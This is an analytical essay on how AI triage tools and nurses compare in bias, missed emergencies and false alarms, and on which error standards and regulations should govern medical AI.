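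In the Kaiser audit of adults, nurses undertriaged 4.0% of visits by Black patients and 3.1% of visits by White patients, a gap of about nine visits per thousand. After Sax and colleagues adjusted for age, vital signs, other illnesses, hospital and several other differences between patients, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. For Black men compared with White women, the figures were 41.0% and 9.9%.

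Some other differences are less expected. Women had a 19% lower risk of undertriage than men, and patients aged 80 or over had a 34% lower risk than those under 30.

These risks are per visit, not per emergency, so if more of one group's visits were emergencies, nurses would undertriage a larger share of that group's visits even if they missed the same share of emergencies in both groups. The audit also judged triage mainly by the care patients later received, which can be unequal. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a registry of nearly 600,000 heart attack admissions in which women received less intensive tests and treatment than men of the same race. Women's lower undertriage rate at Kaiser may therefore partly reflect care they did not get. If doctors also undertreated Black patients, the true racial gap would be wider than 18.5%.

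ALiEM's *mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI* summarizes a 2026 study by Hoffmann and colleagues of 78,411 visits by children aged 5 to 17 with behavioral health concerns. Nurses undertriaged 8.5% of the visits with complete data. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children. They were 31% higher for families who preferred Spanish than for those who preferred English. Underuse of interpreters may be one cause, since a nurse who cannot understand a parent has less information about the child. At Kaiser, though, adults whose main language was not English had a slightly lower risk of undertriage than other adults.

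The 57% overtriage rate mentioned earlier for children with behavioral health symptoms comes from the same study, and it depends heavily on how the study defined overtriage. The study counted a child at level 2 as overtriaged if vital signs were stable, pain was below 7 out of 10, alertness was normal and staff gave no emergency drugs. A quiet child with suicidal thoughts could meet all four conditions and be counted as overtriaged.

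In both studies, Black patients were undertriaged more often and also overtriaged more often. A nurse who was only more reluctant to escalate for Black patients would undertriage them more and overtriage them less. More errors of both kinds suggest that the triage levels matched these patients' needs less closely, although some nurses may also have undertriaged Black patients more while others overtriaged them more.

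### Changing only who the patient is

Researchers can test a model for bias by giving it the same case twice and changing only the patient's sex, race or circumstances. The test needs no reference standard, because the two answers should agree with each other whatever the correct triage level is.

Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs of short cases from records of a Boston emergency department. Each pair had the same complaint, vital signs, history and medicines, but one version described a woman and the other a man, with a first name to match. Five models assigned ESI levels. The two middle columns below follow from the published flip rates and ratios:

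| Model | Pairs given different levels | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Different levels with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |

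Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are systematically sensitive to gender, but the last column casts doubt on this for Nemotron, Mistral and DeepSeek. Without the name, age and gender, the two versions of a case should be identical, yet these models still gave them different triage levels about as often as before, or more often. Most of their flips may therefore be instability unrelated to gender. Removing age also removes useful clinical information, which may have made the answers less stable.

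The direction of the flips is better evidence of bias, because random instability should lower the ratings of men and women equally often. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent about twice as often as the man, and the imbalance disappeared when the researchers removed the name, age and gender. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

An audit that checked only outcomes would have missed this bias. At every ESI level DeepSeek assigned, the shares of women and men who were later admitted, transferred or recorded as dead differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The bias changed too few patients' levels to show up in those averages.

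Telling a model to ignore demographics did not reliably help. The instruction reduced Gemini's imbalance without lowering its accuracy, but Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3%.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added a single phrase about the patient's background to 352 children's cases. They instructed the models not to let such details affect the triage level. When the phrase mentioned the need for an interpreter, Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, moved 17% of the children to a more urgent level and 9% to a less urgent one. When the phrase gave the language as English, it moved 5% to a more urgent level and 14% to a less urgent one. Qwen tended to rate children as more urgent when the family needed an interpreter, whereas nurses in the behavioral health study undertriaged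 Spanish-speaking families more often. A hospital that checked a model only for biases known from human triage could therefore miss biases specific to the model.

A model can also favor one group without being given data on who belongs to it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency. In the Boston records, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients whom nurses had given the same triage level, so the model would tend to rate White patients as more urgent. But hiding the mode of arrival could remove information that helps a model catch emergencies, since Kaiser's nurses undertriaged ambulance patients slightly more often than others.

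### Learning and grading from nurses' decisions

A model trained to reproduce the triage levels nurses assigned learns their biases along with their skill. If the nurses were biased, grading models against those levels can also make an unbiased model score worse than a biased one.

Suppose that 100 women and 100 men all belong at level 2, and that nurses wrongly gave level 3 to 30 of the women and 20 of the men. Here is how two models would score against the nurses' records:

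| | Model that copies the nurses | Model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 100% | 75% |
| Measured overtriage of women | 0% | 30% |
| Measured overtriage of men | 0% | 20% |

The second model corrects the nurses' bias, but the table makes it look inaccurate and too cautious, especially with women.

Using later care as the standard has a similar weakness. Aljohani and colleagues cite an algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were just as sick, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

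Training on nurses' levels can make a model less sensitive to a patient's background. Aljohani and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 cases labeled with nurses' levels. Adding phrases about race or language changed the trained model's answer about 5% of the time, compared with 19% for the original model. The trained model still responded to relevant additions, choosing a more urgent level every time the researchers added that the child was having a seizure.

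But this test detects only reactions to the added phrase. If a nurse without an interpreter writes a shorter history and chooses a less urgent level, a model can learn to treat short histories as less urgent, and it would then repeat the bias even when the patient's language isn't mentioned. The researchers also excluded cases that were mainly about behavioral health, the group in which Hoffmann and colleagues found disparities.

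### Physicians and models on reworded cases

The way a patient describes a problem can matter as much as who the patient is. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from MIT, tested ten physicians and five models on the same reworded cases. The cases came from posts on a Reddit medical forum, messages from invented cancer patients, and two sets of professional test cases. For each case, the physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, needed to be seen in person, and needed a test, referral or other resource.

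GPT-4o rewrote the cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, making the tone more colorful, or making the patient sound less certain. The colorful versions only added words such as "really" or "very". The correct answer was always the majority vote of three physicians who had read the original wording.

On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. Each physician's vote had helped set the correct answer, which favored the physicians. Both scores are less impressive than they look, because always giving the more common answer would have scored about 84% or 85% on each question.

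The physicians' score of 90.5% also does not fit the other published results. Two physicians reportedly gave the same answer 92.7% of the time, and three raters who agreed that often would match their own majority about 96% of the time. The 1.2-point lead is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o was as good as the physicians.

Only the Reddit posts and cancer messages had colorful versions, so the fairest comparison uses those two sources:

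| | Physicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, original | 88.1% | 89.9% |
| Reddit posts, colorful | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Cancer messages, original | 89.9% | 90.8% |
| Cancer messages, colorful | 85.0% | 80.5% |

GPT-4o lost about ten points and the physicians about five. Some of the physicians' loss may come from the scoring, because a physician who read a reworded case had not necessarily voted on its correct answer. Changing or removing the patient's gender lowered GPT-4o's score by only about three points and the physicians' by about two.

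The rewording may have changed the meaning of some cases, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority judgment stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewording, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' stability was expected because the researchers selected the cases for it, but GPT-4o's loss is evidence that it is sensitive to wording.

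Memory could also have made the physicians' answers more consistent, because some of them must have read the same case more than once. The Reddit and cancer cases each had five versions, with three readings per version, so only ten physicians did 15 readings of each case. The paper nevertheless states that no physician saw more than one version of a case.

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The questions also don't measure missed emergencies, because "needs to be seen" covers both a routine clinic visit and a trip to the emergency department. The method is still useful because a chatbot that gives different advice when a patient writes "really" will treat people differently depending on how they express themselves.

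### When everyone makes the same mistake

Gourabathina and colleagues describe a cancer patient with a week of pain and difficulty swallowing. Physicians wanted the patient seen in person whether they read the original text or a rewrite that made the patient sound slightly less sure. After the rewrite, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit, and those four came from different developers. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often models fail together.

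Errors that tend to occur on the same patients are called correlated errors. They limit the value of a second opinion, because

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those patients the second also misses

Suppose that two triagers see 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an emergency. Alone, each misses 20 emergencies and raises 90 false alarms. The department treats a patient as urgent if either triager says so:

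| Second triager's errors | Emergencies both miss | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first's | 4 | 171 |
| Half the same | 10 | 135 |
| All the same | 20 | 90 |

The second triager is equally accurate in every row, but the second opinion changes nothing in the last row. When the errors are independent, the second opinion catches 16 more emergencies but also produces 81 more false alarms.

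Different nurses make partly different mistakes. Suppose 100 hospitals each see one patient with the same unusual form of heart attack, and each nurse has a 20% chance of missing it. The nurses would send about 20 of the patients to wait, but if one of those patients tried another hospital, a nurse there would probably catch it. If all the hospitals relied on one model that could not recognize this form, it would miss all 100 patients, and trying another hospital would not help. The model could still have the same overall error rate as the nurses if it always caught other emergencies that they sometimes miss.

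A mistake shared by every copy of an AI triage system is easier to find, because 100 identical misses form a clearer pattern than 20 scattered ones. It is also easier to correct, because one update can fix it everywhere, but a bad update would spread just as quickly.

Neither nurses nor models fit these extremes exactly. In the Swiss written test, 68 of 69 nurses chose a different triage level from the official one for the same patient with lung disease, while Nemotron often changed its answer when nothing about the patient had changed. But models also make some errors consistently. ChatGPT Health undertriaged the same asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, so asking it again would rarely have helped.

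Using a second model from another company may not help much either. All five models in the study by Young and Matthews assigned level 1 far too rarely by the nurses' standard. Gemini gave it to 1.6% of the cases, compared with 16.8% for the nurses. This may be because none of the models could see the patient.

A hospital choosing an AI system to check its nurses should therefore ask how many of the nurses' misses the system catches. Suppose that nurses miss 20 of 100 emergencies. One system, trained on nurses' decisions, misses 15 of the 100, including 14 that the nurses also missed. Another misses 40, including eight that the nurses missed. The first system is much better by itself, but using the second alongside the nurses would leave eight emergencies unrecognized instead of 14, provided the department could handle its false alarms.

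## Arguments about the standard AI should meet

Even if a hospital knows how many emergencies an AI system misses, how many false alarms it raises and which patients it fails, it still needs a standard to decide whether to use the system. Doctors, lawmakers and researchers have proposed several, and the same system can meet one and fail another.

### One tool at two sites

Suppose a triage tool misses 25 of every 100 emergencies. A rural clinic has no triage nurse at night, so patients who come in must decide for themselves whether to drive an hour to a hospital, and 40 of every 100 with an emergency wait until morning. At a city hospital, experienced nurses miss 20 of every 100 emergencies on average, and the best of them miss 10. For simplicity, assume false alarms are equally common in every case.

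| Standard | Rural clinic at night | City hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Match the average clinician now doing the job | No clinician to compare with | Fails (25 against 20) |
| Match the best clinicians | Fails (25 against 10) | Fails (25 against 10) |
| Miss no more than 5% of emergencies | Fails | Fails |
| Do better than what the patient would otherwise get | Passes (25 against 40) | Fails (25 against 20) |

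People who would use the average clinician as the standard assume that today's care is acceptable. If it is, software that makes as many errors as the nurses leaves patients no worse off on average, and the hospital may save time or money. But today's error rate results from staffing, training and crowding rather than anyone's choice, and in some places it is terrible. In the Swiss written test, nurses at one of the smaller hospitals recognized only 14.1% of the most urgent cases, so a tool could match them and still be dangerous. The rural clinic can't apply this standard until someone decides whose average to use. If it uses the city's 20%, it must reject the tool, and 40 of every 100 patients with an emergency will keep waiting until morning.

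Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a version of this standard in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians. An AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on the US medical licensing exams. It would then work in the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases, before receiving a license for a limited range of tasks in that setting.

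The exam is a weak test of triage. In the Oxford trial, models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56.3%. The supervised period would therefore have to be the main test of triage ability, and a clinic without physicians would need reviewers from elsewhere.

The argument for matching the best clinicians is that a developer can copy software almost for free, while a hospital cannot copy its best nurse. If every clinic could have that nurse, few would settle for an average one. However, most patients at either site never see the best clinician, so a tool can fail this standard and still improve their care. The best nurse's score also partly reflects luck. Suppose 20 nurses each have an 80% chance of catching any emergency, and each triages 50 emergencies. The top scorer will typically catch about 45, or 90%, so chance alone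 could explain the whole gap between the city hospital's average and best nurses. Luck affects an expert panel less, but panels usually work without a queue or a time limit, and a tool cannot outscore a panel whose answers are used to grade it.

The argument for a fixed limit on missed emergencies is that some errors are unacceptable whoever makes them. Such a limit can be set without a human error rate, which is useful because published rates vary so much, and it doesn't loosen if staff get worse. Trauma care has a limit of 5%, though few trauma systems come close to meeting it. However, the measured rate depends on what counts as an emergency. Kaiser's nurses gave level 3 or below to 34% of critically ill patients, but to 14% of those who had a lifesaving measure within an hour. With a 20% limit, the nurses would fail under the first definition and pass under the second. A tool could also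 meet any limit on missed emergencies by flagging every patient, so the standard also needs a limit on false alarms.

The last standard in the table is based only on what changes for the patient. The rural clinic is the strongest example for it, but people near good hospitals can lack care too. WBHM's *Your next primary care doctor could be online only* reports that about 17% of American adults have no primary care physician. One woman near Boston called ten practices, and the few that offered her a doctor had waits of a year and a half or two years.

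However, what the patient would otherwise get can change. The rural clinic might be able to pay for a video link to a city nurse. If that nurse missed 22 of every 100 emergencies, the tool would no longer pass. A cheap tool that is better than having no nurse can also become the reason a clinic doesn't hire one. I think this standard comes closest to what matters to patients, but only if the comparison includes the alternatives a clinic could realistically afford. A license tied to one setting, as Bergman and colleagues propose, would also keep a tool that passed at the rural clinic out of the city hospital, where it would make care worse.

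### Reasons to ask more of AI than of people

One argument for holding AI to a higher standard than human triage is that a model's blind spot affects patients at every hospital that uses it, not just one nurse's patients. Two women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, made this point, saying that a single radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage.

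Scale does not by itself raise the expected number of misses, but it makes a fault shared by every copy of a model worth far more effort to find. Spending $2 million on a study that uncovers one blind spot would make little sense for a single nurse, but it would be well worth it for software that will triage millions of people. Scale is therefore a stronger argument for testing AI more thoroughly than for allowing it fewer errors.

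Another reason for holding AI to a stricter standard is accountability, since a regulator can take away a nurse's license but can't discipline software. *AI in healthcare*, by the UK law firm Browne Jacobson, notes that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a person or an organization has to be held responsible. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 76% of patients would hold the hospital accountable for a misdiagnosis, 70% the radiologist and 55% the developer. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, current liability rules assume that a human is supervising. Clear liability and compulsory insurance would address this problem more directly than a stricter error limit, which would reduce the number of victims but not oblige anyone to compensate them.

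Nurses may also lose skill if software does their triage. Suppose that after some years they miss 30% of emergencies when working without the tool, up from 20%. If the tool is unavailable 2% of the time, this adds only 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate (0.02 × 10). The loss of skill matters much more if the hospital relies on those nurses to catch the tool's mistakes. Eric Bressman, interviewed alongside Bergman, also worries about "never-skilling", in which new clinicians never learn the skill.

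Emanuel and Vinod Khosla, an investor whose firm invests in AI companies, dispute the common view that a weaker tool is acceptable if a clinician checks its work. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA in August 2026, they argue that once AI alone consistently outperforms physicians alone, it also outperforms the two together, because people override good advice. They expect the gap to widen, partly because AI erodes physicians' skills.

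John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. This dispute mostly concerns places like the city hospital, because the rural clinic has no physician at night to keep in the loop. Even in the city, Emanuel and Khosla's claim depends on how accurate the tool is. In the earlier worked example, a nurse who usually caught wrong advice improved on a tool that was right 60% of the time but did worse than one that was right 90%.

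AI can also make errors that no nurse would. Some of ChatGPT Health's answers correctly named diabetic ketoacidosis and still told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Nurses can watch for the mistakes that tired colleagues make, but they are less familiar with how software fails. At the city hospital, such errors may do little harm because a nurse who sees the patient will often notice them, but at the rural clinic nobody checks the tool's answers. This reason for a strict standard is therefore strongest at the rural clinic, even though patients there have the least to lose by trying the tool.

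### The cost of waiting for a better tool

A strict standard can also harm patients. Alastair Denniston, an eye doctor who chairs the UK's commission on regulating medical AI, argues in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare* that absolute safety is not an option and that failing to innovate can endanger patients as much as failing to regulate.

Delay harms patients only where the current tool is already better than the triage they have. Suppose that the rural clinic and the city hospital each see 100 emergencies a year, and that a better tool, which misses only 15, will be ready in two years. If both sites use the current tool until then, the rural clinic will miss 30 fewer emergencies over the two years than it would without the tool (2 × 40 − 2 × 25), and the city hospital will miss ten more (2 × 25 − 2 × 20).

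The benefit of acting early also depends on the terms of the purchase. If the rural clinic has to sign a five-year contract for the current tool, it will miss 125 emergencies in five years. If it waits for the better one, it will miss 40 a year for two years and 15 a year for the next three, which is also 125, so buying early would not reduce the total.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a think tank's draft law for US states, treats waiting times and staff shortages as present harms and sets deadlines for regulators accordingly. A state board would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the application needed an ethics review. If the board missed the deadline, an applicant that swore it met the minimum requirements would automatically get a provisional license for up to 90 days.

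The danger in this approach is that nobody may know yet whether the tool misses 25 of every 100 emergencies or 45. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, an AI warning system for severe infection, to show that a vendor's good results do not guarantee the same in a hospital's own patients. A rural clinic that adopted a tool missing 45 of every 100 emergencies would do more harm than by leaving its triage desk unstaffed.

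The opposite mistake is to ignore human errors. A hospital that bans an AI tool for missing one heart attack may never have counted how many its staff miss.

### What error rates people say they accept

A radiology department in Copenhagen started using an AI tool to sort patients with suspected knee osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint, and the tool misclassified the first patient. The team was surprised by its own skepticism and thought that a human error would probably have caused less fuss.

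*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey held at a morning conference in February 2022. Staff said what error rate they would accept from radiologists and specially trained radiographers reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then what rate they would accept from AI. Forty-five people, including secretaries and administrators, answered both questions anonymously on their phones. The 44 included in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

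Earlier research had found that human readers disagreed with experts on 10% to 14% of such X-rays, and that this AI tool erred on 13%. The staff were therefore asking for an error rate about half that of either the human readers or the tool.

The gap between the error rates respondents accepted from humans (11.3%) and from AI (6.8%) is less certain than the published p-value of 0.002 suggests. The analysis excluded one person who accepted 30% errors from humans and 80% from AI, which may have been a misunderstanding. Including that answer reduces the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3, and a rough recalculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.07. Everyone also answered the question about humans first, which may have affected their answers about AI. The percentages themselves don't show what error rate people would accept in triage, because a wrong report on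 a worn knee is less serious than a missed stroke.

Larger surveys of specialists also found high demands. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, which had about 630 respondents, 64.1% wanted AI to beat the average specialist at screening for disease, and 80.1% wanted it to do so when supporting a specialist's diagnosis. Some wanted it to beat even the best specialist:

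| Group | For screening | For supporting a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists and radiation oncologists | 21.7% | 30.9% |
| Dermatologists | 20.6% | 23.9% |
| Ophthalmologists | 10.5% | 19.0% |

In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, an Australian survey, 30.3% of dermatologists wanted an AI system's error rate to match that of the best dermatologist. It is odd that they asked more of AI when a specialist would still make the decision. Perhaps they saw no use for a system no better than themselves, but an equally accurate system can still help if it makes different mistakes.

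Patients' answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. The Swedish women forgave radiologists for missing a cancer because humans make mistakes, but most expected technology not to. This double standard nearly vanished when researchers made people weigh one feature against another. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding on further treatment. They cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked, and little about whether a human or an AI made the decision or did the checking.

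In the prostate study, only 15% of respondents would let a highly certain AI decide alone, but 52% would accept AI that outperformed radiologists. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 36% gave answers favoring AI over doctors on the number of errors, 29% favored doctors and 35% were undecided. Some of the reluctance in other surveys may therefore come from doubt that AI is more accurate.

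I found little evidence on emergency triage itself. An abstract in *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting* reports that 59 of 74 UK participants were comfortable with a nurse doing their triage, and 15 were ready to use a chatbot. The study came from the company YouDiagnose and excluded 28 people with poor digital skills, who would probably have been less willing to use one.

Experience can also change what people accept. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* covers a tool that moves suspicious chest X-rays up the queue in England's National Health Service. Before using it, radiologists and radiographers said they preferred false alarms to misses. Afterward, they found it overly sensitive, and few still considered that acceptable. Emergency nurses who say they would welcome a cautious triage tool might likewise change their minds after a month of extra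 alarms.

### How much worse a tool may be

No study can prove that two triagers are exactly equal, because some uncertainty always remains. Researchers who want to show that a new method is good enough therefore set a non-inferiority margin, the largest amount by which it may be worse. The method passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies below the margin.

Here are three invented trials in which nurses miss 20% of emergencies and the margin is five percentage points. Each trial has separate groups of patients for the nurses and the tool:

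| Emergencies in each group | Tool's miss rate | Difference, with 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 21% | 1 point (−4.6 to 6.6) | Fails |
| 1,000 | 21% | 1 point (−2.5 to 4.5) | Passes |
| 4,000 | 23% | 3 points (1.2 to 4.8) | Passes |

The tool in the first two rows has the same miss rate in both, and whether it passes depends only on the size of the trial. If 2% of patients have an emergency, each group needs about 50,000 patients to include 1,000 emergencies. The tool in the last row is almost certainly worse than the nurses but still passes, because the trial's margin allows a higher miss rate. Accepting such a tool may be reasonable if it frees nurses for other work, but calling it "non-inferior" is misleading. The trial also needs a margin for false alarms.

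The margin by which an AI tool may do worse than human triage has to be smaller than human triage's own advantage over random choice. In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers without AI advice chose the right patient 62.5% of the time, and random choice would have been right 55.7% of the time. With a margin of seven percentage points, a tool no better than random choice would have passed.

A weak comparator makes this worse. At the small Swiss hospital, a five-point margin would allow a tool that recognized only about 9% of the most urgent cases. Standards can also slip gradually. Suppose that a first tool misses 23% of emergencies and passes against nurses who miss 20%, as in the last row of the table. In trials of the same size, a second tool that misses 26% passes against the first, and a third that misses 29% passes against the second. The third tool misses 45% more emergencies than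 the nurses did. Standards can slip with human comparators too, if nurses lose skill while relying on the tool. Regulators can prevent this by holding every new tool to the original nurses' error rate, or by adding a fixed limit on the miss rate.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients among its high-risk uses. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act does not define by comparison with clinicians. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. MedDeviceGuide, a trade website, puts triage software that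 is not certified as a medical device in the stand-alone group.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) exempts some tools that advise health professionals, provided the professional can review the reasons for the advice and does not rely mainly on the advice itself. Tools for urgent decisions do not qualify, because the user is unlikely to have time for that review and people under time pressure rely more on automated suggestions. The FDA's examples of software that remains a device include an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major center. Software that gives recommendations to patients also counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products.

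This guidance determines what the FDA oversees, but it sets no error rate, human or otherwise. Many devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Comparing a new device with an existing product carries the same risk of gradual slippage as the chain of three tools.

The UK has not settled its rules for medical AI. An independent commission published *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* in September 2026, and the government has yet to respond. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), an announcement by the UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), compares the proposed system to learner drivers' L-plates. New AI models would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorization based on their performance in practice, with monitoring for as long as they were in use. The announcement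 does not mention a human error rate that a model would have to match. In workshops held for the commission, 78 members of the public made accuracy their top priority and wanted no group to get worse care because of AI.

The explicit human baselines are in proposals that are not yet law. Bergman and colleagues suggest the median exam score, and the Cicero Institute's bill would let a supervised system become fully autonomous if it performed at least as well as "human benchmarks." The bill's list of definitions does not specify which humans those are. At the rural clinic, that omission could determine whether a tool gets its license. To limit hindsight, however, the bill classifies a patient's condition by the information reasonably available at the time, so a chatbot would not be at fault for sending a man with chest pain to the emergency department if he turned out to have reflux.

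### Reporting the human score

A rule based on human performance is only as reliable as the human score it uses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, recommends that developers report how many people took the test for comparison, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them. Developers should also report the participants' results, the resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If nobody took the test, developers should explain why a human comparison was not appropriate or feasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment.

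Nothing in this list is specific to weapons. Applied to triage, the list would have required the ChatGPT Health study to explain why it reported no human score to compare with its 52%. It would also have exposed that most of the clinicians in the test of psychiatric triage had no clearly recorded specialty.

Few AI tests meet even part of this standard. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 published tests of how well AI models answer questions about images. Only 49 reported any human baseline, and only one of those stated how long the people had to answer. Time limits can matter a lot in triage. In the Sentinel study, the AI system typically spent more than three times as long on each reading as the clinicians.
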